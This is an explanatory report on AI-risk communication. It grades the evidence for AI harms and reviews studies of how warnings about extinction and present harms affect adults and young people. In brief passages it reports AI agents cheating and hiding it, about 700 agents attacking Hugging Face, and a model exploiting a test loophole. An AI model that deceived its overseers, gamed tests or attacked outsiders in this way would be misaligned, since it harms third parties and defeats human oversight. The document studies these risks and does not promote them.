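Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment get the lowest grade, even though many of the harms that would contribute to them already exist. Nobody has observed those harms combining into a collapse or a permanent loss of human influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the idea that individual harms could build up across society in this way "highly speculative".

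| Harm or scenario | Grade | Main evidence | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Strong | Police scanned over 3 million faces in a year | Down if independent audits contradicted the police figures |
| Biased decisions | Strong | False matches were far more common for Black and Asian people | Down if repeated tests of systems in use found no such gaps |
| Disinformation | Moderate | AI persuades people in experiments, but makes up about 1% of flagged content | Up if researchers showed that AI material had changed votes in an election |
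| Fraud and fake intimate images | Moderate | Many documented cases, but few reliable totals | Up if surveys of victims measured how common they are |
| Cyberattacks | Moderate | Criminals use AI, and models complete simulated attacks | Up if incident records showed that AI had made attacks more frequent or damaging |
| Agents acting outside their task | Moderate | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Up if companies published how often this happens in ordinary use |
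| Biological weapons | Weak | Novices with AI did no better on the main outcome of a small trial | Up if novices did much better with current models; down if a larger trial found no benefit |
| Extinction through misuse | Speculative | No case and no tested route | Up if people used AI in an attack that spread widely despite every effort to contain it |
| Extinction through loss of control | Weak | Agents have cheated and hidden it, but the final steps are inferred | Up if an agent kept running despite determined efforts to stop it; down if engineers could reliably find and correct unintended aims in more capable models |
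| Permanent concentration of power | Weak | AI has helped local governments in China to prevent protests | Up if a government replaced officials or soldiers with AI and then ignored a court or an election |
| Accumulative risk | Speculative | Its ingredients exist, but nobody has seen them cause a collapse | Up if a country recovered much more slowly from a shock because AI had damaged trust in its institutions |
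| Gradual disempowerment | Speculative | An argument about what governments do when they need people less | Up if governments became less responsive to voters as AI replaced workers; down if voters kept their influence despite widespread automation |

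## How adults respond to warnings of extinction and of present harm

When choosing warnings, teachers and campaigners have to consider how people will respond as well as how strong the evidence is. People may be indifferent to a well-supported warning, and a warning about one danger may make them care less about another. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on adults in the United States and Britain.

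### Does reading about extinction make people care less about bias?

Critics of the 2023 pause letter claimed that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

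Each experiment had four groups. Three of them each read five news headlines, with a few introductory lines for each headline. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity, another's dealt with present harms, and the third's with AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

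Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be. Not every experiment included every question. The table compares people who had read about existential risk with the control group. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

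| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
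| Likelihood of present harms | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Most of the changes for present harms are increases, although only one is clearly more than chance. Increases are the opposite of what distraction would cause, and Häggström had suggested they might happen.

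The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which barely missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is the study's strongest evidence for crowding out, though the paper's title doesn't reflect it. Hoes and Gilardi did not replicate it in June, when they had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. The two experiments weren't identical, since half of the May participants were British while all of the June participants were American, and people rated one statement about present harms in May but several in June. The two results average to a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real. The June figures also imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely.

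Participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if they took the question literally, since the end of humanity should have a greater impact than misinformation. Perhaps a scale that stops at ten doesn't leave enough room to show the difference. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes the result as greater concern about present problems, which fairly summarizes the likelihood ratings but doesn't mean that people would mind extinction less.

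### Concern is not a budget

Participants answered straight after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show what months of news coverage would do or whether the small changes lasted.

Ratings also do not measure what people would give up. Suppose a man rates his concern about bias at 8 and about extinction at 4, and splits £120 a year between two charities in the same proportion, so bias gets £80. He then watches a documentary on superintelligence, and his concern about extinction rises to 6 while his concern about bias stays at 8. If he still gives £120, bias now gets about £69. If the documentary leads him to give £140 instead, bias still gets £80.

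Whether attention to extinction risk crowds out attention to present harms depends partly on whether the total coverage, money or time can grow. A news site can publish more articles about AI when interest rises, and a donor can give more. Class time is fixed, so evidence about public concern does not settle how to divide it.

Hoes qualified her claim when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of what happens when people treat AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence that warnings of extinction do not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

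The published result also does not cover the reverse effect. Safety researchers might want to know whether people who hear a lot about bias become less worried about extinction.

### Attention, money and laws

Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument and has since said publicly that he was wrong. He separates a version about individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from one about the coalitions that lobby governments, and he doesn't think either has come true. He cites President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which he thinks benefited both camps despite their reluctance to work together. Narayanan expects people to keep control of AI, so he had no obvious reason to concede this to the safety side.

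The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". The AI Safety Summit that Britain held a few days later is a better example for the critics. Of its four round tables on risk, three covered subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That division is reasonable if ministers give those other processes as much of their time.

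Grants, which are easier to count than attention, grew for two groups working on present harms after a spring full of news about extinction in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. DAIR, which had published the reply to the pause letter, received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

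These figures show little more than that funding for AI ethics did not collapse immediately. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the publicity. Nobody knows what the same organisations would have received if the extinction statement had never appeared. Funding for safety could also have grown faster over the same period, as Silva's count of conference papers suggests safety research did.

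Google searches from January 2022 onwards show a similar pattern, with exceptions. A statistical model compared searches about existential risk with searches for 14 topics, people and organisations associated with AI ethics. It found no clear effect for most of them. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and those for Bender by 0.4, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. The model assumes that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which is implausible in a year when AI was in the news every day. For example, a lawsuit over training data could by itself have changed the copyright figure.

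The person who assembled the search and grant data worked in AI governance and said they were closer to the safety camp. Their choice of topics and grants is therefore worth checking, although they did include the copyright result, which would have been easy to leave out. The data also end in 2023.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as steering politicians towards laws about future AI, and the second is that these effects detract from efforts to address present harms. It notes that the first could be true without the second. It concludes that the claims are "largely unsupported", which does not mean they have been disproved.

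Apart from a few rows in the table above, the only evidence that one concern might help the other is an experiment with 82 people. They answered questions about AI safety and about bias, and those who got the safety questions first gave more support to policies against bias. However, the experimenter compared three attitudes in both directions, and six independent comparisons would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The experiment was also a project for a course on AI safety, and the experimenter argued that the two fields complement each other.

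A reader objected that the two fields' policies can still conflict, and that a government that truly feared extinction might restrict civil liberties. This could make present harms worse even if nobody was distracted from them.

To settle the question, a study would have to run for months and make people choose between causes. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand adults to receive a weekly newsletter about extinction, present harms, both, or an unrelated topic such as gardening. At the start, after six months and again a year later, each person would divide a real sum of money among charities. The list should include causes unrelated to AI, because donations to prevent extinction might replace donations to animal charities, for example, rather than donations to AI ethics.

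Studying governments would require a separate experiment, in which randomly chosen legislators receive briefings on extinction and researchers count their later questions and bills about bias. In schools, the obvious experiment would compare classes that spend all ten hours on present harms with classes that spend eight hours on present harms and two on extinction, then give both groups the same exam on present harms.

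### Which warnings make people act

Campaigners need people to act, but concern often doesn't lead to action. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, calls this the "mobilization gap" in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. The Lab planned to show people texts about different AI harms and measure both what they said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

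The Lab reported the results of a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms, and the Lab combined their answers into an index. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score of all.

Extinction came last by a wide margin, but its score of 14 does not mean that 14% of participants would act to prevent it. Environmental damage, the leading harm, scored exactly 100, which suggests that the other scores are relative to it. Whether extinction was a seventh as mobilising as environmental damage depends on what a score of zero represents.

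By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This makes the trial more convincing than one that only asks about intentions, though signing a petition is about the easiest political action. The Lab acknowledges in its proposal that messages which work in an experiment may fail outside it. The news may also have affected the results. A scandal broke during the trial over sexualised images that people had made with the chatbot Grok, and the Lab noticed a surge of anger about child safety in the written answers, so the ranking might have been different in another month.

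The Lab asked for $52,750 for the project. Its funders in the previous year included the Climate Emergency Fund, which could raise doubts about the top score for environmental harms. Preregistration makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, and an online experiment by Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, also found that environmental messages work. Negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

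Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to compare messages. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling.

In the simplest version of this method, a message's score is the percentage of showings in which people chose it as best, minus the percentage in which they chose it as worst. If 100 people see a message, and 30 call it the best of the four and 10 call it the worst, it scores 20. A score of zero means that people chose it as best and worst equally often. Unlike ratings, this method doesn't let respondents call every message important. But the scores are only relative, so some message has to come last even if all of them are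 persuasive.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, which might encourage university lecturers. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can lower the theme's average a lot. "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so poorly that it pulled down the average for the mental health theme.

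The two tests agree on which theme came last but not on which came first. Job losses led in America but scored only 58 in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test an environmental theme, so we don't know whether one would have beaten job losses in their test. They also have an interest in the subject, since they work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their stated aim is to mobilise the public. However, they believe that extinction is a real danger, so they probably weren't hoping for it to score poorly.

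### Why extinction does badly, and when it does better

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with anything they can't relate to their own lives. Their test compares messages, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Nuclear war seems to be a counterexample. In 1983 the television film *The Day After* showed Americans the aftermath of a nuclear attack and helped change opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that Hiroshima was in every school curriculum by then and that many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This answer is consistent with the explanation about personal relevance, but the film's effect is hard to reconcile with the explanation about death, because the film was almost entirely about death.

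Other experiments also suggest that distance is a large part of the problem. In two preregistered experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write stories about what a distant policy risk would mean for their own lives, which made the risks feel closer. In the message study *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only hypothetical story, as the others came from news reports.

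Engagious, an American research firm, came across another way to make catastrophe believable. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage as they hear it.

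In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. They began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and scenarios that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

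The comparison isn't controlled, because Engagious also replaced a weak argument about AI making people stupid, and the new script admitted that the dangers sounded like Hollywood. The summary doesn't include the number of participants or the client's name. Still, the reactions fit the other tests. To accept an executive's warning, people have to trust someone whose motives they may doubt, but they can picture an incident.

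Engagious recommends a script that starts with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, then moves on to Hugging Face, and ends with catastrophe and regulation. A joint course would follow a similar order. But Engagious chose this order because it persuades people, and a teacher would need a better reason to use it.

### Popular policies and small protests

Polls give the impression that voters care about advanced AI, though a politician might conclude the opposite from the message tests. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports one of 1,007 likely US voters.

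| Poll | Position | Support | Alternative, where respondents had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% | |
| Future of Life Institute | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% | |
| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% | |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | 78% | No regulation: 8% |
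| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | 66% | Ban on more powerful systems: 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban | 63% | No regulation: 17% |

Both organisations want stricter control of advanced AI and published their own polls, so the wording of the questions deserves attention. The AI Policy Institute described its mandatory standards as measures to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. The alternative it offered left all responsibility to users, which few people would choose whatever they thought about AI.

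The table also shows that support for a measure depends on the alternative offered. 63% of voters prefer a ban to no regulation, but only 21% prefer a ban to safety standards, so supporters and opponents of a pause can each cite an accurate figure. In the same poll, support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% when the alternative was an unregulated one to 38% when it was one with safeguards. Support for some form of control is much more stable than support for any particular measure. Across eight wordings, support for federal oversight never fell below 59%. British opinion seems similar. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, also finds that the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation.

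When the Future of Life Institute asked people to rate reasons against developing advanced AI, extinction was among the most supported. A few weeks later, it came last in the American message test. These results are compatible because the questions differ. People who accept that advanced AI might cause extinction have an excellent reason not to build it, but they may still be unwilling to give up their free time over it.

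Agreeing with a pollster takes less effort than joining a protest, and most people act on only a few of their beliefs. AI also competes with many other concerns. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *Effective AI Outreach* cites another American survey in which 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. It treats this as a puzzle, arguing that those 22% should be very worried. But people can expect a serious harm without thinking about it often, as many do with heart disease.

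A rough calculation shows how quickly support can shrink between a poll and a protest. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, 37% of American adults, or 370 out of every 1,000, were concerned that AI could end the human race. Suppose that one in ten of those 370 considers it among the most urgent problems, and that one in ten of that smaller group would go to a protest. Both fractions are invented, but they would leave about four protesters out of 1,000 people, even if everyone answered the poll honestly.

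Policies can also be popular for reasons unrelated to extinction. In the first round of its tests, Engagious found that people supported all six of its proposed policies, including incident reports and an off switch, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. A majority in favor of an off switch can therefore include both people who fear superintelligence and people with other concerns, such as a mother whose son was upset by a chatbot.

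Behaviour outside surveys is roughly what the message tests would predict. PauseAI's protest in London in February 2026, its largest up to then, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, though signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest. But campaigners who talk about extinction don't always need large numbers of supporters. ControlAI, a British campaign with three staff, persuaded more than 100 members of Parliament from different parties to support AI safety measures publicly. A message that doesn't move most voters may still persuade a few hundred legislators who have time for a private briefing.

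### Persuasion and understanding

The message tests measured whether people found a text compelling or wanted to act on it. A text can succeed at both and still leave its readers with false beliefs. So even if jobs and children hold people's attention and extinction does not, that alone does not show that a course should concentrate on jobs and children.

Trippenbach and colleagues note that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. A widely reported suicide after conversations with a chatbot can therefore make such deaths seem more common than they are. They openly recommend stories like this to campaigners, "regardless of how common they may be". A teacher who used the same story would have to say how common such deaths are, or admit that nobody knows, even though either would weaken the story's effect.

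The nerve agent story raises the same problem, because it was the most compelling of the set and the only one that hadn't happened. *The As-If Machine* warns that personal stories may also overshadow the political side of a problem, because earlier research found that accounts of individual cases sometimes leave opinions about the wider system unchanged. A pupil moved by a story about one wrongful arrest could resolve to be kinder to strangers but form no opinion about how the police should use face recognition.

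The Hugging Face script is the hardest case, because the incident is real and belongs in a lesson. Engagious describes its effect on the focus groups as "science fiction becoming science reality". That description is accurate for the cheating and the attack on outsiders, but not for anything close to extinction. Participants who went from doubt to horror learned something true, but some probably also concluded more than the incident supports.

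Campaigners would count that as a success if it led people to support an off switch, which is defensible because an off switch may be a good idea anyway. A teacher has to judge success by what pupils understand. Suppose two pupils hear the whole story and can both explain which steps between the Hugging Face incident and extinction are still missing. One declines to sign a petition because of those missing steps, and the other signs because she thinks the risk is too high to wait. Both have understood the lesson, but a message test would record the first as a failure and the second as a success. To measure what they had learned, the test would need a question about what the incident does not show, and a campaign has little reason to pay for one.

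## What alarming lessons do to young people

A pupil might understand the Hugging Face incident and still be too worried by it to sleep. The message tests measured what adults found persuasive, so a teacher can't use them to judge how likely this is. Researchers know a fair amount about how young people feel about AI, but much less about how lessons affect those feelings.

### What young people already worry about

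In February and March 2026, Gallup asked 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 how AI makes them feel. The table shows how many agreed with each answer (*The AI Paradox*, 2026).

| AI makes me feel | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Not measured | 49% | 69% | 28% |
| Anxious | About the same as 2026 | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
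| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |

Curiosity was the most common emotion Gallup measured in 2026. Zach Hrynowski, a lead author of the report, said in an Education Week interview, Walsh's *Frustration, Skepticism* (2026), that anger and anxiety are now the most prevalent, but this is true only of the four emotions that Gallup measured in both survey years. A teacher planning a lesson on AI can expect more interest than the headlines about angry teenagers suggest.

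Young people who use AI every day are much less anxious about it than those who never use it. The survey can't show whether familiarity reassures people or anxious people avoid AI.

The anger seems to be mostly about work. Hrynowski suggested in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that it may come from poorer prospects in entry-level jobs. Among those with jobs, 48% told Gallup that the risks of AI at work outweigh the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. Eight in ten of the whole sample also thought AI tools were at least somewhat likely to make learning harder.

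The trend is similar among slightly older people. According to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026), the share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 40% in 2024 to 55%. In Sweden it rose from 24% to 45% in one year. But in more than half of the 37 countries in the study, adults under 35 most often said they were equally concerned and excited.

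None of these figures shows how many young people worry about extinction. Gallup's report includes no question about it. Better evidence comes from asking teenagers to raise their own concerns, as Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Teens Share 6 AI Anxieties*, did with an Australian AI Youth Council of 20 people aged 13 to 17. They describe six anxieties:

- distrust of the people who lead AI companies
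- AI's environmental cost
- shrinking careers
- a threat to their own thinking
- an effect on their creativity
- punishment for using AI at school

The list does not include extinction. Many of the concerns were about how adults build, sell and police AI, so these teenagers were already thinking about power and responsibility. Twenty volunteers from one Australian state can't represent teenagers in general, but other studies found similar worries. Secondary students in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) were more concerned about AI replacing workers than about having to learn to use it. A survey in TechRadar's August 2026 article *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* found that nearly half of young people expected AI to harm their careers, and that young people were suspicious of leading figures in AI.

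Researchers can also miss a fear by not offering it as an answer. Heilala, Sikström and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception*, gave 163 Finnish upper-secondary students a checklist of 14 concerns about using AI for schoolwork. The students most often ticked inaccuracy, bias, cheating, and becoming less critical and creative, but extinction was not on the list.

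Many students take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously when researchers ask about it. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), about 40% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. Their agreement doesn't show that they were distressed, though.

Together, the surveys suggest that most young people worry about jobs, schoolwork and whether they can trust AI's leaders. Some probably also fear extinction, but nobody has measured how many.

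### What clinicians have written

Clinicians have begun to write about "existential" anxiety over AI, but they mostly don't mean fear of extinction. *AI and Existential Dread* (2026), Edgington and Nelson's short commentary for people who treat children and adolescents, describes a dread of being replaceable. Adolescents are working out who they are, and a teenager who sees a machine write a better poem than hers may wonder why she should learn to write one. Edgington and Nelson recommend asking patients open questions about AI, because standard checklists may miss such fears. They also suggest acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people act on their values without first getting rid of a difficult thought.

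The commentary is an argument and includes no case reports or trial. Edgington and Nelson say that clinicians are beginning to hear young people describe such fears, but give no examples or numbers, and they cite a single article for the claim that adolescents feel inadequate beside AI. The therapies they recommend are established treatments for other kinds of distress, but nobody has shown in a trial that they help with this kind.

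Some of the advice also fits fear of replacement better than fear of extinction. Edgington and Nelson want adolescents to learn that AI isn't conscious. This might comfort someone who compares herself with a chatbot, but it doesn't address the argument about loss of control, which doesn't depend on consciousness. A therapist who used it to calm a well-read seventeen-year-old could lose his trust.

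*‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (2026), by Grant Blashki, a doctor at the University of Melbourne, opens with a remark from a patient who, he writes, was uneasy but not clinically anxious. He thinks most people don't worry about an AI apocalypse day to day, but that these fears surface when there is news of AI systems behaving strangely. If he is right, teachers should expect questions in the weeks after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, whether or not the topic is on the syllabus.

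Blashki has found that his patients' worries usually ease once they become specific and actionable. He suggests naming the worry, reading fewer alarming headlines, learning how AI works in one's own field and asking who is responsible when it fails. The advice is sensible, but it is based on his experience with patients, and he doesn't report having tested it. It is also harder to follow for extinction than for privacy, because a pupil's fear of superintelligence can get worse as it becomes more specific.

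### What happens before and after a lesson

No published study seems to have measured schoolchildren's feelings before and after lessons on AI catastrophe. The two closest are a study of extinction that included hardly any students and a study of pupils that didn't cover extinction.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In both surveys, respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

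Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

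The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take such changes as a sign of greater clarity, but a teacher could find them worrying. These people had heard a single hour on one of the most disputed questions in the field, led by a speaker with a firm opinion. If fifteen-year-olds react the same way, a visiting speaker could leave a class more certain than the evidence allows, even if the host is sceptical.

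The comparison with a school is loose. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. The surveys also had no questions about emotions, so it's unknown whether the talk frightened the people who raised their estimates.

*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a one-day workshop for pupils aged 12 to 17 at three schools. The pupils learned how AI works and discussed bias and misinformation. They then studied either deepfakes and privacy or AI's effects on careers, depending on their school's timetable. The researchers surveyed 205 pupils before the workshop and 163 afterwards.

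Pupils reported knowing much more about AI after the workshop, but their attitudes hardly changed. They were about as likely as before to think AI's effect on society would be positive. Of five questions about attitudes and worries, only the one about jobs showed a statistically significant change, and that change was small and its significance borderline.

This is mildly reassuring evidence that a day that covers present harms, such as bias and misinformation, need not make pupils gloomy about AI. But the questionnaires were anonymous, so Bergh and colleagues could compare only the two groups, not how each pupil's answers changed. They also had no control group, and 35 pupils at one school didn't return the second questionnaire. If the most upset pupils were among those 35, the results would look better than they should.

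In interviews for *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025), students who had expected the worst said they were less fearful after working with generative AI during the course. They had feared for their careers, and using the tools showed them what the tools couldn't do. Using today's chatbots can't ease fears about future systems in the same way.

University students may also cope with a frightening lecture by joking about it. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton spoke to a University of Chicago course called Are We Doomed?, which also covered nuclear war, climate change and biological threats. When a student asked about safeguards on AI, he replied, "My advice is to be seventy-six." Galchen, who wrote about the class for The New Yorker, reported that the students laughed. Their laughter shows that the mood in the room was bearable, but it doesn't show how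 they felt that night.

### Climate change and nuclear war in the classroom

Researchers have studied how young people feel about other threats to civilisation that schools have taught about. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of those surveyed, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. Those who thought their government was failing to act tended to be more distressed.

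This may carry over to AI, since the Australian teenagers also distrusted the people in charge. A lesson that leaves pupils thinking no responsible adult is working on the problem could be more upsetting than one that describes the same danger and the people trying to prevent it.

Scientific Frontline's *Growing up in the Anthropocene* (2026) describes a survey that measured several kinds of environmental anxiety in more than 10,000 Australian high-school students. Students whose anxiety made it hard to work or study had the lowest well-being. Diana Cárdenas Mesa, one of the researchers, calls concern itself "a healthy and legitimate reaction". A teacher covering AI should therefore not count every worried student as harmed, but a student who can no longer concentrate on homework needs help.

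Researchers have also studied whether taking action helps. In a survey of 284 American students published in 2022, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues found that climate anxiety was less strongly associated with symptoms of depression among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning. They found no such difference for individual action, such as saving energy at home. Maria Ojala found that Swedish 12-year-olds who concentrated on solving the problem tended to feel worse in general, unless they also had reasons for hope. So giving an anxious child a list of tasks may not be enough.

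All these studies are correlational, and none assigned pupils to different lessons, so they can't show what effect a lesson has. Cheerful students may be more likely to join a campaign, and depressed students may worry more about everything.

The comparison with AI is also weak when it comes to solutions. A climate teacher can tell pupils with confidence that lower emissions will mean less warming, but an AI teacher can't be as confident about which measures would prevent a loss of control, because researchers disagree. An AI teacher can truthfully say, though, that the catastrophe may never become possible. Some pupils will find this comforting, while others may find uncertainty harder to live with than bad news.

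Nuclear war is closer to AI extinction in other ways. Both would be sudden, both depend on decisions by a few people, and a child can do little about either. In 1983 the National Education Association, America's largest teachers' union, and the Union of Concerned Scientists published *Choices*, a unit on conflict and nuclear war for junior high schools. President Reagan accused it of frightening and brainwashing children.

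Reagan's accusation combined two complaints that need different evidence. Checking whether a unit is biased means reading it and comparing it with the arguments it leaves out, while checking whether it frightens pupils means measuring their fear. A lesson could be balanced and still terrify a class, or one-sided and soothing. Critics of a lesson on AI extinction should say which complaint they are making.

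American teenagers were afraid of nuclear war at the time. In Monitoring the Future, an annual national survey, the share of high-school seniors who often worried about it rose several-fold between the mid-1970s and 1982, as relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened. But most of that rise came before *Choices* existed, so the unit can't have caused it.

The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gathered other evidence about children's nuclear fears by giving questionnaires to about a thousand pupils. Many of the answers were alarming, but the pupils weren't a random sample, and asking about nuclear war encourages pupils to mention it. Surveys on AI extinction would have the same problem. Researchers could reduce it by asking pupils what worries them before mentioning AI.

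The comparison is also imperfect because nuclear weapons existed and everyone agreed on what they could do. Pupils had to live with the danger whether or not a teacher mentioned it. A teacher who covers superintelligence may be introducing pupils to a danger that some experts think doesn't exist.

### Angelou's list of teaching failures

*Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety* lists five ways a course can go wrong. Eleni Angelou, who teaches both ethics and safety, wrote it while preparing to teach her course for the fourth time.

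| What goes wrong | Her remedy |
|---|---|
| Alignment seems a lost cause | Emphasise the work on alignment and governance, how students could join it, and the option of a pause |
| The danger seems to come from nowhere | Teach the history of AI and how researchers arrived at today's language models |
| Students get more excited about what AI can do than about its risks | Explain the concepts clearly, in terms familiar to industry, with many examples |
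| Students ask why the course isn't about racist or sexist algorithms | Present these as misalignment that is already happening |
| Students finish with nothing to do next | Connect the course to their own subjects, further courses, careers or activism |

These failures have mostly not happened in her own classes, so the list is an experienced teacher's forecast. Nobody has tested her remedies. The first and last failures are the most likely to affect pupils' well-being, because both can leave pupils helpless. Blashki's advice and the climate studies give some support to her remedies for these two.

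The first remedy could also give pupils false confidence if a teacher uses it to cheer them up, because a long list of research projects shows that people are trying but not that they are succeeding. It would be more honest to show one thing that researchers have managed to do, such as catching a model that exploited a loophole in a test, and one thing they can't yet do.

Angelou teaches university students. A psychology student can follow her advice to take another course or look for a job in the field, but a twelve-year-old can't. A class of that age would need smaller actions, such as writing to a politician or questioning a visitor from an AI company. Teachers should describe them as ways to take part, without implying that one class's letter will prevent a catastrophe.

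### Whether silence protects pupils

The case for saying nothing about existential risk is that pupils who have never heard that AI might kill everyone can't worry about it, and most seem to have other worries. Children have to attend school, so a school has a stronger duty not to frighten them than a website they chose to visit. If a lesson does frighten them, they may have nobody to talk to when it ends.

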